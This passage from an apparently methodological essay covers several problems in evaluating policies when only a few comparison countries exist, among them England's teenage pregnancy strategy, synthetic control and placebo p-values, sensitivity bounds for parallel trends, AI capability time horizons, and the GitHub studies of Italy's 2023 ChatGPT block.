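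The strategy's leaders have made this defence harder to use. In *Teenage Pregnancy Strategy for England*, another letter responding to the study by Wellings and colleagues, Hadley, Ingham and Chandra-Mouli credited the success to the "combined effort of a number of individual components", coordinated at national, regional and local level. They did not mention any comparison country. If the success depended on the combination, people in Scotland hearing one component on the radio should have made little difference there, and England should have improved more than Scotland.

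Craig and colleagues gave another argument against spillover. In England, conception rates fell fastest in the poorest areas, which also received the largest grants, and this made the grants look effective. But rates also fell fastest in the poorest parts of Scotland, where no such grants existed.

Some policies applied to more than one country but were not spillovers from the strategy. Wallace and Hadley list payments to teenagers who stayed in education and changes to benefits, both of which covered Scotland and Wales, and measures to encourage family doctors throughout Great Britain to discuss long-acting contraception. The comparison removes the effects of these policies along with everything else the countries shared. This is an advantage when judging the strategy, provided the strategy did not cause the policies.

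The figures for 2000 to 2007 are harder to dismiss. Wallace and Hadley note that England's rate fell slowly in those years while Scotland's was flat or rising. Scotland's rate then began to fall steadily, two years after Scotland adopted its own strategy. Someone comparing the two countries in 2007 might reasonably have concluded that England's strategy was working. A defender of the strategy could now say that it made England's rate fall sooner than it otherwise would have, and that Scotland caught up by copying it.

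Choosing 2000 as the first year helps this argument. In Baxter's model with the extra change of slope in 2008, Scotland's rate drops by about 2.4 per 1,000 in 1999, just before the flat stretch begins, and England's drops by about 1.5. England's rate then falls faster than Scotland's by 0.13 per 1,000 a year. Over the nine years to 2007, these two differences nearly cancel, and England's total fall is only about 0.3 per 1,000 larger than Scotland's.

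That is not a clean test, because the model estimates a single difference in slope for the whole period to 2016. If England gained a lead early and lost it later, the two would partly offset each other. A separate analysis ending in 2007 would be more informative, though it would rest on even fewer years. Wales adopted a strategy a year after England and its rate fell in much the same way, so people who think England's strategy worked and people who doubt it can both cite Wales as evidence.

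### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

A study's failure to find an effect is evidence that the policy had none only if the study would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter.

Before interpreting the results, Baxter calculated how likely his main models were to detect a true effect of a given size:

| True effect, per 1,000 per year | Chance of detection, Scotland | Chance of detection, Wales |
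|---|---|---|
| 0.5 fewer pregnancies | 24% | 26% |
| 1 fewer pregnancy | 60% | 63% |
| 2 fewer pregnancies | 98% | 99% |

These yearly changes add up, so even the smaller ones matter. An effect of 1 per 1,000 a year would have amounted to 12 per 1,000 by 2010, about as much as England's rate had fallen by then. The study had roughly a 40 percent chance of missing an effect that big.

Now that the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effects remain possible. In the comparison with Scotland, it extends to 0.74 fewer pregnancies per 1,000 per year. Baxter and colleagues do not convert this into a total, but their model counts 1999 as the first year of the new slope, so 2010 is the twelfth, and 12 × 0.74 is almost 9 per 1,000 (counting eleven years gives about 8). The strategy would have been responsible for about three quarters of the fall up to 2010 at that end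 of the interval, and would have added about 7 pregnancies per 1,000 at the other. These totals leave out the further uncertainty about a one-off jump in 1999.

Both extremes are unlikely. The best single estimate, 0.08 a year, comes to about 1 per 1,000 by 2010. The estimate from the comparison with Wales is slightly in the opposite direction, and its interval allows a benefit of at most 6 per 1,000 by that year. The version with the 2008 change of slope is much more precise, and limits the benefit against Scotland to 0.30 a year, or less than 4 per 1,000 by 2010. Baxter did not make it his main model, partly because he could not satisfactorily explain the 2008 change, and he had added the term after looking at the data. Readers who accept that something happened to all three countries around then can reasonably give the narrower interval more weight.

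Even a reduction of 3 or 4 pregnancies per 1,000 girls would be worth having. England had about 900,000 girls aged 15 to 17, so it would mean roughly 3,000 fewer pregnancies a year by 2010. That may or may not justify £280 million, but it would mean the strategy had some effect.

The width of the interval also weakens one of the arguments against spillover. Baxter and colleagues say that if local spending prevented pregnancies at the rate Wellings and colleagues estimated, the effect should be visible at the border with Scotland. Spending of £280 million comes to about £190 for each of England's roughly 1.5 million girls aged 13 to 17. At 6.2 percent per £100, that would lower the rate by about 12 percent, or 5 to 6 per 1,000. The main comparison with Scotland cannot exclude an effect of this size, so the two studies do not contradict each other on the percentage scale. But the absolute estimate,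 8.2 per 1,000 for each £100, implies a reduction of more than 15 per 1,000, which is well outside the interval.

The comparison provides its strongest evidence against the claims that made the strategy famous. Halving the rate in ten years required a fall of 2.33 per 1,000 each year, and the study would almost certainly have detected an effect of that size. The estimate of 1.41 a year from England's figures alone is also outside both intervals. The strategy did not cause most of the fall from 46.6 to 18.8, unless it had the same effect in Scotland and Wales.

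Baxter and colleagues summarise their finding as "little, if any, effect on pregnancy rates", which fits the evidence. They go further in their conclusion, saying that their analyses suggest the same decline would have happened without the strategy and that other countries should not use it as a model. The first claim is a reasonable best guess, though the intervals leave room for a modest benefit. The second depends on who bears the burden of proof. A government asked to spend a comparable sum could fairly expect evidence that the strategy worked, and a study that finds none is a reason to hesitate, even if it cannot prove the strategy useless. The comparison did not test the strategy's other aim, supporting teenage parents, so these conclusions do not apply to it.

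### What may have caused the shared decline

Comparing countries can show that they shared a cause without identifying it, so the case against the strategy does not depend on finding the true explanation. A plausible explanation that fits the timing would still make the case more convincing. Craig and colleagues note that births to teenage mothers also fell rapidly after 2007 in New Zealand, Spain, Denmark and the United States.

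Craig and colleagues suggested investigating long-acting contraception, such as implants and injections, as a possible cause. A teenager with an implant does not need to remember a daily pill, and use of these methods among young people grew substantially in England, Scotland and Wales between 2004/05 and 2013/14. The timing fits the British downturn well, but it is less certain that the increase was large enough to explain it. Wellings and colleagues found that barely one in six teenage women used these methods even after the increase. British guidance to doctors also cannot explain what happened in New Zealand or Spain, though contraception may have improved there too.

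Teenagers were also staying in education longer. In England, the share of 17-year-olds in full-time education rose from 58.7 percent in 2001 to 73.8 percent in 2010. Girls who expect to finish school and start a career have more reason to avoid pregnancy. In the national surveys that Wellings and colleagues analysed, young women with few or no qualifications were much more likely to have conceived before 18. But some of them will have left school because they became pregnant, so the association overstates how much schooling protects against pregnancy. A gradual rise in schooling also explains a slow decline in teenage pregnancy more easily than a sudden turn in 2007 or 2008.

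The third candidate is the change in adolescent behaviour that may have followed the spread of broadband and smartphones. Unlike a British policy, smartphones arrived in many countries at about the same time. But so did the financial crisis, and timing alone, which once made the strategy look successful, is weak evidence for either explanation.

Baxter looked for better evidence by examining 89 reviews of research on what reduces teenage pregnancy. None offered more than weak evidence that any one cause had lowered the rate of a whole population. Of the twelve high-quality reviews of school lessons aimed at preventing pregnancy, ten found no effect. Three of five reviews of newer contraceptive methods found some benefit, and both high-quality reviews of policies that promote education were favourable. He found no reviews on whether digital media had changed teenage behaviour enough to affect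 pregnancy. Most researchers had evaluated programmes, which have budgets and start dates, and paid much less attention to broad social changes that might have affected every country at once.

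## What the statistics can show when there are only a few countries

Baxter and colleagues had fifteen comparison countries, so they could not have obtained a p-value below about 0.06, however large the effect of England's strategy. Someone evaluating an AI law may have only five or ten comparison countries, with a year or two of earlier records and an outcome that grows tenfold in a year. Many of the statistical remedies come from studies of American states, which are more numerous and more alike than the usual comparison countries.

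### How a synthetic control gets its weights

The weights in a synthetic control are the solution to a minimisation problem, which Abadie and colleagues set out in their study of California's tobacco programme. Number the treated country 1 and the $J$ comparison countries from 2 to $J+1$. The researcher lists $k$ characteristics from before the policy, such as income or earlier values of the outcome, and writes $X_{jm}$ for the value of characteristic $m$ in country $j$. The computer then looks for the weights $w_j$ that minimise

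$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} v_m\Big(X_{1m}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_jX_{jm}\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_j\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j=1$$

The number $v_m$ sets how much characteristic $m$ counts in the match. Abadie and colleagues chose these numbers so that the blend would track cigarette sales before the programme as closely as possible. With the resulting weights $w_j^*$, the estimated effect in year $t$ is the treated country's outcome minus the blend's:

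$$\hat\alpha_t = Y_{1t}-\sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j^*\,Y_{jt}$$

For California, the characteristics were income, the share of young people, cigarette prices, beer consumption, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The best blend was 33.4 percent Utah, 23.4 percent Nevada, 19.9 percent Montana, 16.4 percent Colorado and 6.9 percent Connecticut. The other 33 states in the donor pool got a weight of zero. Cigarette sales in 1988 were 90.1 packs per person in California, 91.6 in the blend, and 114.2 on average across all 38 states in the pool.

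Because the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, a blend always lies within the range of the places that make it up. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales in the donor pool in every year before 1988, so no blend of the other states could match it. A country that leads the world in AI use would pose the same problem. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the fit is poor.

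A good fit can also mislead. An equal mix of a rich and a poor country may match a middle-income country's income but not its use of AI, if use rises sharply only above a certain income. Limiting the donor pool to similar countries reduces this risk but leaves fewer countries to draw on.

The weights depend only on data from before the policy, so a researcher can publish them on the day it takes effect, before anyone knows which choice of countries would make the policy look better.

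### The smallest possible p-value

The placebo test on countries ranks them by the ratio that Baxter and colleagues used, the average squared gap after the policy date divided by the average squared gap before it. If $r_j$ is this ratio for country $j$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of comparison countries with } r_j\ge r_1}{J+1}$$

California's ratio was about 130, and none of the other 38 states had one as large, so the p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses placebo tests of this kind on European patents.

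The top of the fraction can never be less than 1, so the p-value can never be less than $1/(J+1)$:

| Comparison countries | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 |
| 11 | 0.083 |
| 15 | 0.063 |
| 19 | 0.050 |
| 38 | 0.026 |

With eleven comparison countries, the lowest p-value the test can give is 0.083, so even a law that ended voice-cloning fraud overnight would miss the conventional threshold of 0.05. A reader who sees "p = 0.083, not significant" should therefore check the number of countries. Nineteen comparison countries are just enough to reach 0.05, provided that the treated country ranks first. If an unrelated upheaval pushes one comparison country above it, the p-value doubles to 0.10.

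Reaching nineteen by adding countries that have little in common with the treated one tends to make a real effect harder to notice, because no blend fits those countries and their placebo gaps are large. Dropping the countries that fit badly raises the smallest possible p-value again. When Abadie and colleagues kept only the states that their method fitted nearly as well as California, 19 of the 38 remained, and that minimum rose from 0.026 to 0.05. They prefer the ratio partly because it makes such a cutoff unnecessary.

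The p-value also supports a weaker conclusion than it would in a medical trial. It would be an exact probability if a lottery had decided which country got the policy. Otherwise it shows only how unusual the treated country's gap is, and countries that pass pioneering laws may have been unusual already.

When there are very few comparison regions, Abadie and colleagues suggest pretending that the policy started on an earlier date, instead of pretending that another country adopted it. Monthly records provide dozens of possible false dates, but a false start in March and another in April use nearly the same data, so the two tests are far from independent. These tests also show only how much the series drifted in the past, which is a poor guide if AI has since made it more volatile.

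### A million users in one country

Evaluators who compare only a few countries often have data on many people or firms. A survey might cover 10,000 firms in the treated country, and a software company's logs might cover millions of users. Samples this large can make an estimate look far more certain than it is.

Conley and Taber (2011), in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, explain the problem with the standard model:

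$$Y_{jt}=\alpha\,d_{jt}+\theta_j+\gamma_t+\eta_{jt}$$

Here $d_{jt}$ is 1 when country $j$ has the policy in year $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the policy's effect. The term $\theta_j$ is a permanent difference between countries, and $\gamma_t$ is a change common to all of them. The last term, $\eta_{jt}$, is a shock to one country in one year, such as a recession or a national scandal about chatbots.

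With one treated country and a large number of comparison countries, difference-in-differences gives

$$\hat\alpha \approx \alpha + (\bar\eta_{1,\text{after}}-\bar\eta_{1,\text{before}})$$

The term in brackets is the effect of the treated country's own shocks. Adding comparison countries averages out their shocks but doesn't change this term. Including more people from the treated country doesn't reduce it either, because a national shock reaches everyone there and so remains in their average.

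Suppose that half the firms in a country use AI, and a survey of 10,000 firms measures this share before and after a law. The sampling error in the change is about 0.7 percentage points, so a rise of 3 points is more than four standard errors. Suppose also that separate national shocks each year typically push the share 2 points up or down. The change between two years then has a typical error of about 2.9 points, and a rise of 3 points is unremarkable, at about one standard error. Surveying a million firms would cut the sampling error to 0.07 points, but the total error would fall only from 2.9 to 2.8.

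Conley and Taber use the other countries to learn about the treated country's luck. These comparison countries did not adopt the policy, so their outcomes show how far a country can drift without it. The researcher fits the model and calculates how much the unexplained part of each comparison country's outcome changed at the policy date. The spread of these changes is an estimate of how large the term in brackets could be.

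Conley and Taber applied their method to Georgia's HOPE scholarship, which from 1993 paid tuition fees for students with good school grades who attended a public college in the state. Their data covered 34,902 people in Georgia and 41 comparison states (counting the District of Columbia), and college attendance rose by an estimated 7.8 percentage points. The usual correction for shocks shared by people in the same state gave a 95 percent interval of 5.8 to 9.7 points, while Conley and Taber's method gave an interval of −1.0 to 20.7 points.

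In about 90 percent of cases, the noise estimated from the comparison states lay between −11 and +9 points. If noise had raised Georgia's result by 9 points, the scholarship's true effect would be about −1. If noise had lowered it by 11, the true effect would be about 19. The 90 percent interval therefore runs from −1 to 19, which includes zero, so the scholarship may have had no effect.

This approach assumes that the treated country's shocks resemble those of the others. That is doubtful if the treated country is Luxembourg and the rest are the size of Germany, since small countries tend to have more erratic figures. Conley and Taber offer a version that allows for population. The approach also needs many comparison countries. With 41 comparison states and one treated state, the estimated distribution moves in steps of 1/41, so the number of comparison states again limits how small the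 p-value can be.

When there are only a few countries, a researcher can reduce the data to country averages and assume the shocks follow a particular distribution. *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data* (2007) shows that standard large-sample formulas approximate the uncertainty poorly when groups are few, and that in some cases the right replacement is the t distribution, whose thicker tails give wider confidence intervals. But the results depend heavily on the assumed distribution, and with a handful of countries there is hardly any way to check it.

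A well-known minimum wage study is an extreme case, with only one treated state and one comparison state. It compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania, which had not. Data from two states at two dates give a single difference-in-differences, so surveying more restaurants cannot separate the effect of the wage increase from the effect of a bad year in New Jersey. Conley and Taber suggest checking such a study by collecting data from many more states.

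Counting pairs of countries instead of countries also makes a sample look larger than it is. *To Adopt or Not to Adopt* (Aytug, 2026) estimates the euro's effect on trade between 15 countries, which make 105 pairs. The 39 pairs that don't share the euro all include Britain, Denmark or Sweden. Britain is in 14 of them, so a British recession would affect all 14 at once.

### Shared trends of unequal strength

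The model above assumes that a shared trend, $\gamma_t$, moves every country by the same amount, which is often wrong. For example, the contraceptive pill scare of 1995 raised teenage birth rates in Britain much more than in the other countries in Baxter and colleagues' blend.

Abadie and colleagues use a more general model. Leaving out the measured characteristics, a country's outcome without the policy is

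$$Y_{it}=\delta_t+\lambda_t\,\mu_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

$\delta_t$ is the part of the shared trend that affects all countries equally, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random noise. $\lambda_t$ is a further shared influence, such as the spread of cheap AI tools, and $\mu_i$ is how strongly it affects country $i$. Subtracting a comparison country 0 from treated country 1 leaves, on average, a false effect of

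$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\lambda_{\text{after}}-\lambda_{\text{before}})$$

Difference-in-differences fails when the countries respond unequally to something that is changing. If they respond equally, $\mu_1=\mu_0$ and the false effect is zero. It is also zero if $\lambda$ does not change, because the countries then differ by a constant amount that the subtraction removes.

Suppose that $\lambda$ rises from 10 to 20, and that the treated country responds with strength 1.5, one comparison country with strength 1 and another with strength 2. If the policy has no effect, the outcome rises by 15 in the treated country, by 10 in the first comparison country and by 20 in the second. The policy then appears to add 5 when the treated country is compared with the first country, and to subtract 5 when it is compared with the second. The average of the two comparison countries responds with strength 1.5, so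 it also rises by 15 and gives the correct estimate of zero.

Nobody can observe these strengths directly, but a synthetic control infers them from the years before the policy. If $\lambda$ rose and fell over many of those years, only a blend with roughly the right strength could have tracked the treated country throughout. This is the method's main advantage over ordinary difference-in-differences, and it is why the method needs a long pre-policy record.

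A good fit before the policy is no reassurance about what comes next if $\lambda$ hardly moved during that period. For example, if the policy arrives along with the first widely used chatbots, the earlier record contains no reaction to chatbots. Countries that would later respond very differently all look alike in that record, so any blend of them fits.

With a short record, the weights may also fit random noise. Abadie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting bias. This limit shrinks as the number of periods before the policy grows, but it rises with the number of countries in the donor pool, because a larger pool offers more ways to match the noise by chance. A researcher who adds countries to get a lower p-value should therefore also have more years of data.

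### When the outcome doubles every few months

AI progress is an extreme case of a shared trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

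Imagine that companies release every new model in market A immediately and in market B three months later. They have always done this, and it has nothing to do with any law. On the day B's new AI law takes effect, the best model available in A has a horizon of 10 hours. The best model in B is three months behind, so its horizon is $10/2^{3/3.6}$, or 5.6 hours. A year later both figures have grown about tenfold:

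| | Law takes effect | One year later | Change in hours | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A | 10.0 | 100.8 | +90.8 | +3.33 |
| Market B | 5.6 | 56.6 | +51.0 | +3.33 |
| B minus A | −4.4 | −44.2 | −39.8 | 0 |

The law had no effect, and market B is still exactly three months behind. But when AI capability is measured in hours, difference-in-differences gives an estimate that the law reduced B's capability by almost 40 hours.

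This is a case of unequal strength. A market that receives everything three months late behaves like one that gets 56 percent of the shared growth, because $2^{-3/3.6}$ is 0.56. The trend multiplies the difference between the markets, and subtraction cannot remove a difference that keeps multiplying. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months and B is $L$ months late, then

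$$\log_2 Y_A-\log_2 Y_B=\frac{L}{d}$$

With $L=3$ and $d=3.6$ the gap is 0.83 doublings on the first day and 0.83 a year later, so the estimated effect is zero.

A change in the lag would still show up. Suppose companies respond to the law by waiting six months instead of three. A year later, B's best model has a horizon of 32 hours instead of 57, and the gap has grown from 0.83 doublings to 1.67. Multiplying the extra 0.83 doublings by 3.6 months per doubling gives the three months of added delay. This is a real change for people in B, because the best model they can use at any given moment has a horizon about 44 percent shorter.

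Logarithms remove the false effect only while the growth rate is constant. METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a three-month lag is a gap of 0.43 doublings, and at the recent pace it is 0.83. If the acceleration coincided with a law in B, the logarithmic comparison would show a loss of 24 percent even though the lag never changed. It is safer to measure the lag itself, as the number of months B took to match each level of capability A had reached, because a change in the speed of progress does not affect that number.

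Uncertainty about the measure affects the trend much less than it affects the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in these human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels out when their logarithms are compared, but in a comparison of hours it would multiply the false effect too.

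However, equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not always equal steps in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models pass through the easy range quickly, and a market three months behind enters it later, so the logarithmic gap could widen and then close again while the lag stays at three months. This would distort the older data that a researcher might use as the pre-policy record.

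Other outcomes need different scales. The share of firms using AI cannot exceed 100 percent, so it may follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. If this is a standard logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds (users divided by non-users) rises in a straight line. On that scale, the gap between two countries stays constant if one follows the same curve a fixed number of years behind the other. Data from the years before the policy can help show which scale suits an outcome.

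### How far parallel trends would have to fail

Since nobody can confirm parallel trends, a researcher can ask instead how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, turn this into a calculation. They write the difference-in-differences estimate for each period after the policy as the true effect plus a bias $\delta_t$, the amount by which the countries would have diverged anyway. The usual assumption is that this bias is exactly zero. Rambachan and Roth assume only that it bears some relation to the divergence before the policy. One version of their rule limits the drift in each period, $g_t=\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}$, which is how much further the countries diverge in that period. For every period after the policy,

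$$|g_t|\le \bar M\,G$$

where $G$ is the largest drift, in either direction, in any period before the policy. The researcher then tries different values of $\bar M$. At $\bar M=0$ this is the ordinary parallel trends assumption, and at $\bar M=1$ the future may be as bad as the worst of the past.

In the second version of the invented fraud example, the law appeared to prevent 15 complaints per 100,000. Suppose complaints in the two countries had already diverged by 6 per 100,000 in the year before the law. With $\bar M=1$, the true effect lies between 9 and 21 complaints prevented, and with $\bar M=2$, between 3 and 27. The range reaches zero at $\bar M=2.5$, which is called the breakdown value. A reader who thinks the countries could plausibly have diverged by two and a half times as much as before, even without the law, cannot conclude from this comparison that the law worked.

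The bounds widen with time because each year may add more drift. Two years after the law, $\bar M=1$ allows a total bias of 12, compared with 6 after one year. A claim about a law's long-run effect therefore needs a larger estimate, or less drift before the law, than a claim about its first year.

Another version suits slow changes, such as population ageing. It assumes that the existing drift continues but allows its slope to change by a limited amount from one period to the next. If complaints in the treated country had been falling by 6 a year relative to the other country, that drift alone would explain 6 of the 15, leaving an effect of 9. Allowing the slope to change by up to 3 gives a range of 6 to 12 for the effect.

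Researchers can also narrow the range if they know the direction of a bias. If banks in the treated country introduced better identity checks in the same month, the checks would tend to reduce fraud and make the law look more effective than it was. If researchers rule out bias in the other direction, the range for $\bar M=1$ shrinks to between 9 and 15 complaints prevented.

In *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, Mendez (2026) applies the method to the expansion of Medicaid, which appears to have raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points. The data, described in *Sensitivity Analysis for Parallel Trends in Difference-in-Differences Using honestdid in Stata*, come from 22 states that expanded the programme in 2014 and 16 that never did. The finding stops holding at a value of $\bar M$ between 1.5 and 2. Most people would probably consider that fairly solid, though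 an unrelated change twice as large as any in the preceding years would be enough to explain the result.

Rambachan and Roth add a margin for statistical error to their bounds. Calculating it requires assuming that the estimates roughly follow a bell curve and that the researcher knows how widely they scatter. Neither assumption is safe when only one country adopted the policy, because one country's shocks do not average out. A simpler option is to count national shocks as part of the bias and report the bounds without the margin. Rambachan and Roth note that in 2018 Manski and Pepper calculated such bounds for American gun laws, using figures for the whole population.

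The past may also be a poor guide to the size of the bias. In the example of markets A and B, the gap in hours widened by about 4 in the year before the law and by about 40 in the year after, so the false effect is ten times the largest earlier drift. Sensitivity analysis would not correct for using the wrong scale, since a researcher working in hours who allowed for $\bar M=2$, or even $\bar M=5$, would still conclude that the law had done great harm.

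In *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, Kwon and Roth (2024) explore an alternative to fixed bounds, in which the researcher starts by assigning probabilities to different violations of parallel trends. This avoids a sharp line between possible and impossible biases, but with few years of data, the answer will depend heavily on those starting probabilities.

### Getting more evidence out of few countries

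Conley and Taber's intervals, placebo rankings and sensitivity analysis show the uncertainty more accurately but do not reduce it. Newer forms of synthetic control can make better use of the same data, but each needs its own assumptions, and none increases the number of treated countries. Aytug lists one that corrects for an imperfect fit, another that combines synthetic control with difference-in-differences, and a third designed for donor pools that the policy may have affected.

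A longer record before the policy adds information. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog compares two otherwise identical studies and argues for preferring the one with ten more periods of earlier data, because differences in trend have had more time to emerge. A longer record can also narrow the bounds on how sharply the trends might diverge. Under the rule based on the largest earlier drift, it could instead widen them, since it may include a worse year, but that would still be useful to know. For AI, though, records from before 2022 may describe a different technology.

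Adding a second treated country strengthens the test the most. With twelve countries, one of them treated, the test can only compare that country's result with the other eleven, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. If two of the twelve adopt the policy, there are 66 possible pairs, and the smallest possible p-value drops to 1/66, or 0.015. Averaging the results from two countries also partly cancels out chance events that affected only one of them.

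This works only if the two countries' shocks are separate. All 27 members of the European Union may come under a law on the same day, but they also share a single market and the same energy crises, and most share a currency. Treating them as 27 independent tests would repeat the mistake of counting users. If most of the relevant shocks are Europe-wide, the EU is closer to one treated unit than to 27.

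Researchers can also look at an outcome in the same country that the law should not affect. Abadie and colleagues mention a study of whether computer skills raise wages, which checked its result by running the same analysis on pencils, telephones and calculators. For the fraud law, researchers could use fraud that does not involve voices, such as fake parcel-delivery texts. If those complaints fell just as much in the treated country relative to its neighbours, better policing or a change in reporting is a more likely explanation than the law. If they did not, many of the national shocks that could have produced the result become less plausible. The check fails if the law pushes fraudsters from cloned voices to text messages, because the second outcome is then affected too. But it takes little work, and unlike a larger sample of victims, it provides evidence about chance events in the treated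 country.

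## Sudden bans: the studies of Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded the next day by blocking Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT, the chatbot it had launched four months earlier. According to *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025), the regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI had also failed to report a breach on 20 March that exposed subscribers' chat histories and payment details and affected 440 users in Italy. It reopened the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

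A sudden block is easier to study than most laws. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, point out that the regulator gave no warning, so hardly anyone could have reacted early. The regulator also acted over privacy, rather than in response to an unusual month for Italian programmers or companies, so a return to normal is a less likely explanation than it was in Connecticut. Neighbouring countries under the same EU data protection law kept access. The end of the block provides a second test, because an effect of losing access should fade once access returns.

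Over four weeks, countries have little time to diverge for other reasons, but a comparison can measure only short-run effects. Single days can also affect the results over such a short period, including Easter, which fell on 9 April.

### Three estimates from GitHub

Three of the studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It keeps a public, time-stamped record of what each user does, and many users list their country.

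Kreitmeir and Raschky published *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) while the block was still in force. They compared 1,786 developers in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that the Italian group's output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

That figure covers only releases, packaged versions of a program for others to download, and only developers whose profiles named a company or other organisation. On an average day 2.4 percent of them published a release, and the block appeared to lower this by 1.2 percentage points. Italy had about 960 such developers, so we would expect about 23 to publish a release on each of the two days, and the estimate implies about 12 fewer per day. Given the standard error, the fall could be anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. Three broader measures of activity showed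 no clear change, and none of the four measures changed among developers without an organisation.

The same two economists replaced this paper a year later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied 36,358 developers, added Spain to the comparison countries, and compared the four working days from 27 to 30 March with those from 3 to 6 April. They now measured whether a developer produced anything on a given day, such as a code change. They found no clear effect across all Italian developers.

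Developers who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, whom the paper calls less experienced, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 8 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Users who had joined earlier closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), which Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret as a sign that the ban hurt routine work. But the drop in closed issues is no longer statistically significant, even at the 10 percent level, once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested.

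A chatbot could make beginners less productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong. People shown the wrong answers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also mention that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Either explanation would apply to the chatbot of spring 2023, but today's models are far better at programming.

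The third study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They counted each developer's weekly contributions of code and new projects, matched Italian developers with similar ones abroad, and adjusted for the number of working days in each country. Italian output fell by 6.4 percent during the block and then returned to about its earlier level. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2 percent.

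| | Comparison countries | Period | Measure of output | Estimated change in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | 2 working days before, 2 after | Chance of a release on a given day | −50% (users with an organisation) |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before, 4 after | Chance of any output on a given day | No clear effect overall; +8% for newer users |
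| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | Number of contributions per week | −6.4% overall; −15.2% for the newest users |

Bonabi and colleagues report the 6.4 percent fall in reverse, as a 6.4 percent gain in productivity from access to ChatGPT. They also report that access raises "knowledge sharing", such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6 percent. But knowledge sharing did not clearly fall when Italians lost ChatGPT. It rose after the block ended, compared with the weeks before it began. Italians had access in both periods, so it is hard to see how access alone could explain the difference.

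The withdrawn 50 percent result is still being cited. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of chatbot use in Italy, cites the 2023 paper for a "significant drop in coding productivity" and does not mention the version that replaced it.

### Why one event gave different answers

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the time window. They argue that software development goes through cycles of design, coding and testing, so four days are too few to show the effect of losing a tool. Their own weekly estimates don't support this explanation. Compared with the last week before the block, Italian output was 7.9 percent lower in the first week, 2.9 percent in the second, 0.7 percent in the third and 7.4 percent in the fourth. The largest fall came in the first week, which contains the four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, so the two papers disagree about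 the same few days.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, so very active developers weigh heavily in their average. If the block slowed the most prolific developers while a few occasional ones became more active, both results could be right. But when Kreitmeir and Raschky used the logarithm of the number of contributions, newer users still appeared to gain.

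The studies also define inexperienced users differently. Bonabi and colleagues count the newest quarter of accounts as novices, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is about half of the accounts in their sample. Both groups may include experienced programmers, since a senior engineer can open a new account.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding of no overall effect also depends on a statistical choice. Their main model gives Italy its own straight-line trend, fitted to only eight working days. When they leave that trend out, they find that Italian developers as a whole were about 5 percent more likely to produce something after the block began, a clearly significant increase. Neither version of the model shows the fall that Bonabi and colleagues report.

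The choice of starting point matters more for Bonabi and colleagues' estimate. In early February, Italian output relative to the comparison countries was about 6 percent higher than in the last week before the block. Averaging the weekly estimates suggests that output fell by about 4 percent, rather than 6.4, when measured against only the last four weeks before the block. The return to normal after 28 April is better evidence for an effect, because a steady decline would have continued. But the recovery does not follow the dates closely, since output was slightly higher in the third week of the block than in either of the first two weeks after the block ended.

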